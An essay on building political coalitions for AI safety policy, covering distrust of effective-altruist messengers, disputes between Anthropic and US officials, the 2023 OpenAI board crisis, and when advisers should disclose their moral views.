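Useful AI policy may still be possible when people are divided. In Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the most promising measures are those people want for unrelated reasons. Laws to stop China from stealing AI models appeal to senators who care about national security and to those who fear losing control of AI. Whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports may also have wide support.

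Trump opposes pacing and any binding regulation, so the size of the coalition matters. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. If they all voted for an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. An advocate who insisted that all these legislators accept longtermism first would not get the votes.

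### When people distrust the messenger

A measure that everyone could accept can still fail because of who proposes it. In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to its new AI Safety Institute. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI and founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. VentureBeat's unnamed sources said the objectors feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

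The Commerce Department appointed Christiano head of AI safety the following month. In its announcement, the department stressed his technical record and said he would design and run tests of advanced models, especially for abilities that matter to national security. This was a reasonable but partial answer to the objections. People with very different moral views want the same tests, but their views matter more when someone decides which results are bad enough to act on. If the institute had published its methods and left that decision to others, a sceptical colleague could have checked Christiano's work without trusting his philosophy. Since the sources were anonymous, outsiders can't tell how many staff objected.

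Political attacks have been harder to answer. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that would hurt its competitors. Amodei replied by listing policies on which the company and the administration agreed. He also pointed out that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so it was unlikely to hurt start-ups much.

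Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of using effective altruist rhetoric to disguise an attempt to force the military to submit, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Anthropic replied that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. It promised to fight the label in court.

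Neither reason depends on effective altruism. The first is a claim about engineering, and many Americans who have never heard of the movement would accept the second. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people at two rival companies urged their employers to resist the same pressure, while those employers were reportedly negotiating to take Anthropic's place. Anthropic's reputation made it an easy target for Hegseth, but its limits were specific enough for outsiders to judge them apart from that reputation.

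When Amodei and Altman called for pacing in September 2026, Sacks told them to go ahead, arguing that they set the pace themselves and could slow down without a new law, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He also told them to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic, because they could face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a cyberattack. O'Callahan had already answered a similar charge. He knew other signatories of the July letter, believed they were sincere, and suspected that critics found it more comfortable to look for hidden motives than to take the warning seriously.

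Sincerity is hard to prove, and Anthropic's training delay didn't prove it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had also just listed its shares on the stock market. The blogger accepts that the company moved something, because its prospectus mentioned a delay and a false statement there carries legal risk. That risk persuaded the blogger more than anything Anthropic's leaders could have said about their values.

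### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A commenter on thezvi's post thought that employees' letters work best against their own management, and gave OpenAI as an example. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

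A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that his conduct didn't require his removal. Many commentators instead treated the events as a revolt against effective altruism, because two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to the movement. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. The chair of the new board responded by citing the review's conclusions.

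The directors and the staff may still have had different priorities. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told the company's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. A board whose first duty was to humanity could sincerely believe that. The employees' careers were at stake, as was a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many of them would therefore have wanted the company to survive, regardless of their views on humanity's future.

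The board could legally dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make anyone stay and work for his successor. It also gave the staff only a brief, general explanation, so even an employee who cared a lot about safety had little reason to take its side. Shared moral values might have made the staff somewhat more patient with the directors, but evidence supporting the decision would probably have helped more.

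A board with unusual values can probably still steer a company if it uses its power in ways that people expect. Suppose OpenAI's directors had announced a year earlier that they would delay any model that failed a certain test, and then delayed one for three months. Investors and staff might have complained, but they would have known the rule in advance, and few would have resigned. Removing a popular chief executive without warning required far more trust than the board had. A board that expects to need such a step should first make sure it can get reliable information without relying on the chief executive and can explain its decision publicly.

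### What partners need, and what they should be told

Partners in a coalition need to agree on some facts, such as what an AI system did in a test or how an escape happened. They also need to agree on who makes decisions and how to appeal them, which partly answers the complaint that a small group is choosing for everyone. Finally, they need commitments with specific dates and thresholds, so that each side can tell when the other has broken one. Amodei's proposal for embedded assessors would help, because a critic who distrusts Anthropic's motives could ask the assessors whether a delay took place.

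None of this requires a shared view of the far future, but it leaves open whether the people who steer AI safety work should tell their partners their own view.

Openness about values is useful because a board can set sensible limits on a biased grant officer only if it knows which way she leans, and the same applies to a minister with a longtermist adviser. People who conceal their values also look bad if they are found out. In March 2025 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told *Wired* that she didn't identify with effective altruism and thought the term was outdated. Critics on the EA Forum quickly pointed out that she is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and that her brother Dario was an early signatory of the movement's giving pledge. She may have been sincere, since people can leave a movement or marry a member without sharing its views, but her answer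 gave the critics a reason to ask what else the company was playing down.

There are good reasons not to make people who steer AI safety work declare their moral theory in public. Many people would find this similar to the religious tests for public office that the US constitution forbids. Opponents could use the declarations to dismiss sound advice, as Hegseth did with Anthropic's limits. A minister would also learn little from them, since two people who call themselves longtermists can disagree about every budget.

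A better rule is to disclose a moral view when it changes the advice. An adviser who recommends spending $10 billion on AI safety could add that the case holds even if only people alive today count. If she recommends a refuge for the survivors of a catastrophe, she should say that most of the benefit goes to people not yet born, and let the minister decide how much that matters to voters. Directors and grantmakers choose the goals, so they should also tell the public plainly what they prioritize, who funds them and what they stand to gain. An engineer who runs tests to a written specification shouldn't have to disclose her moral views.
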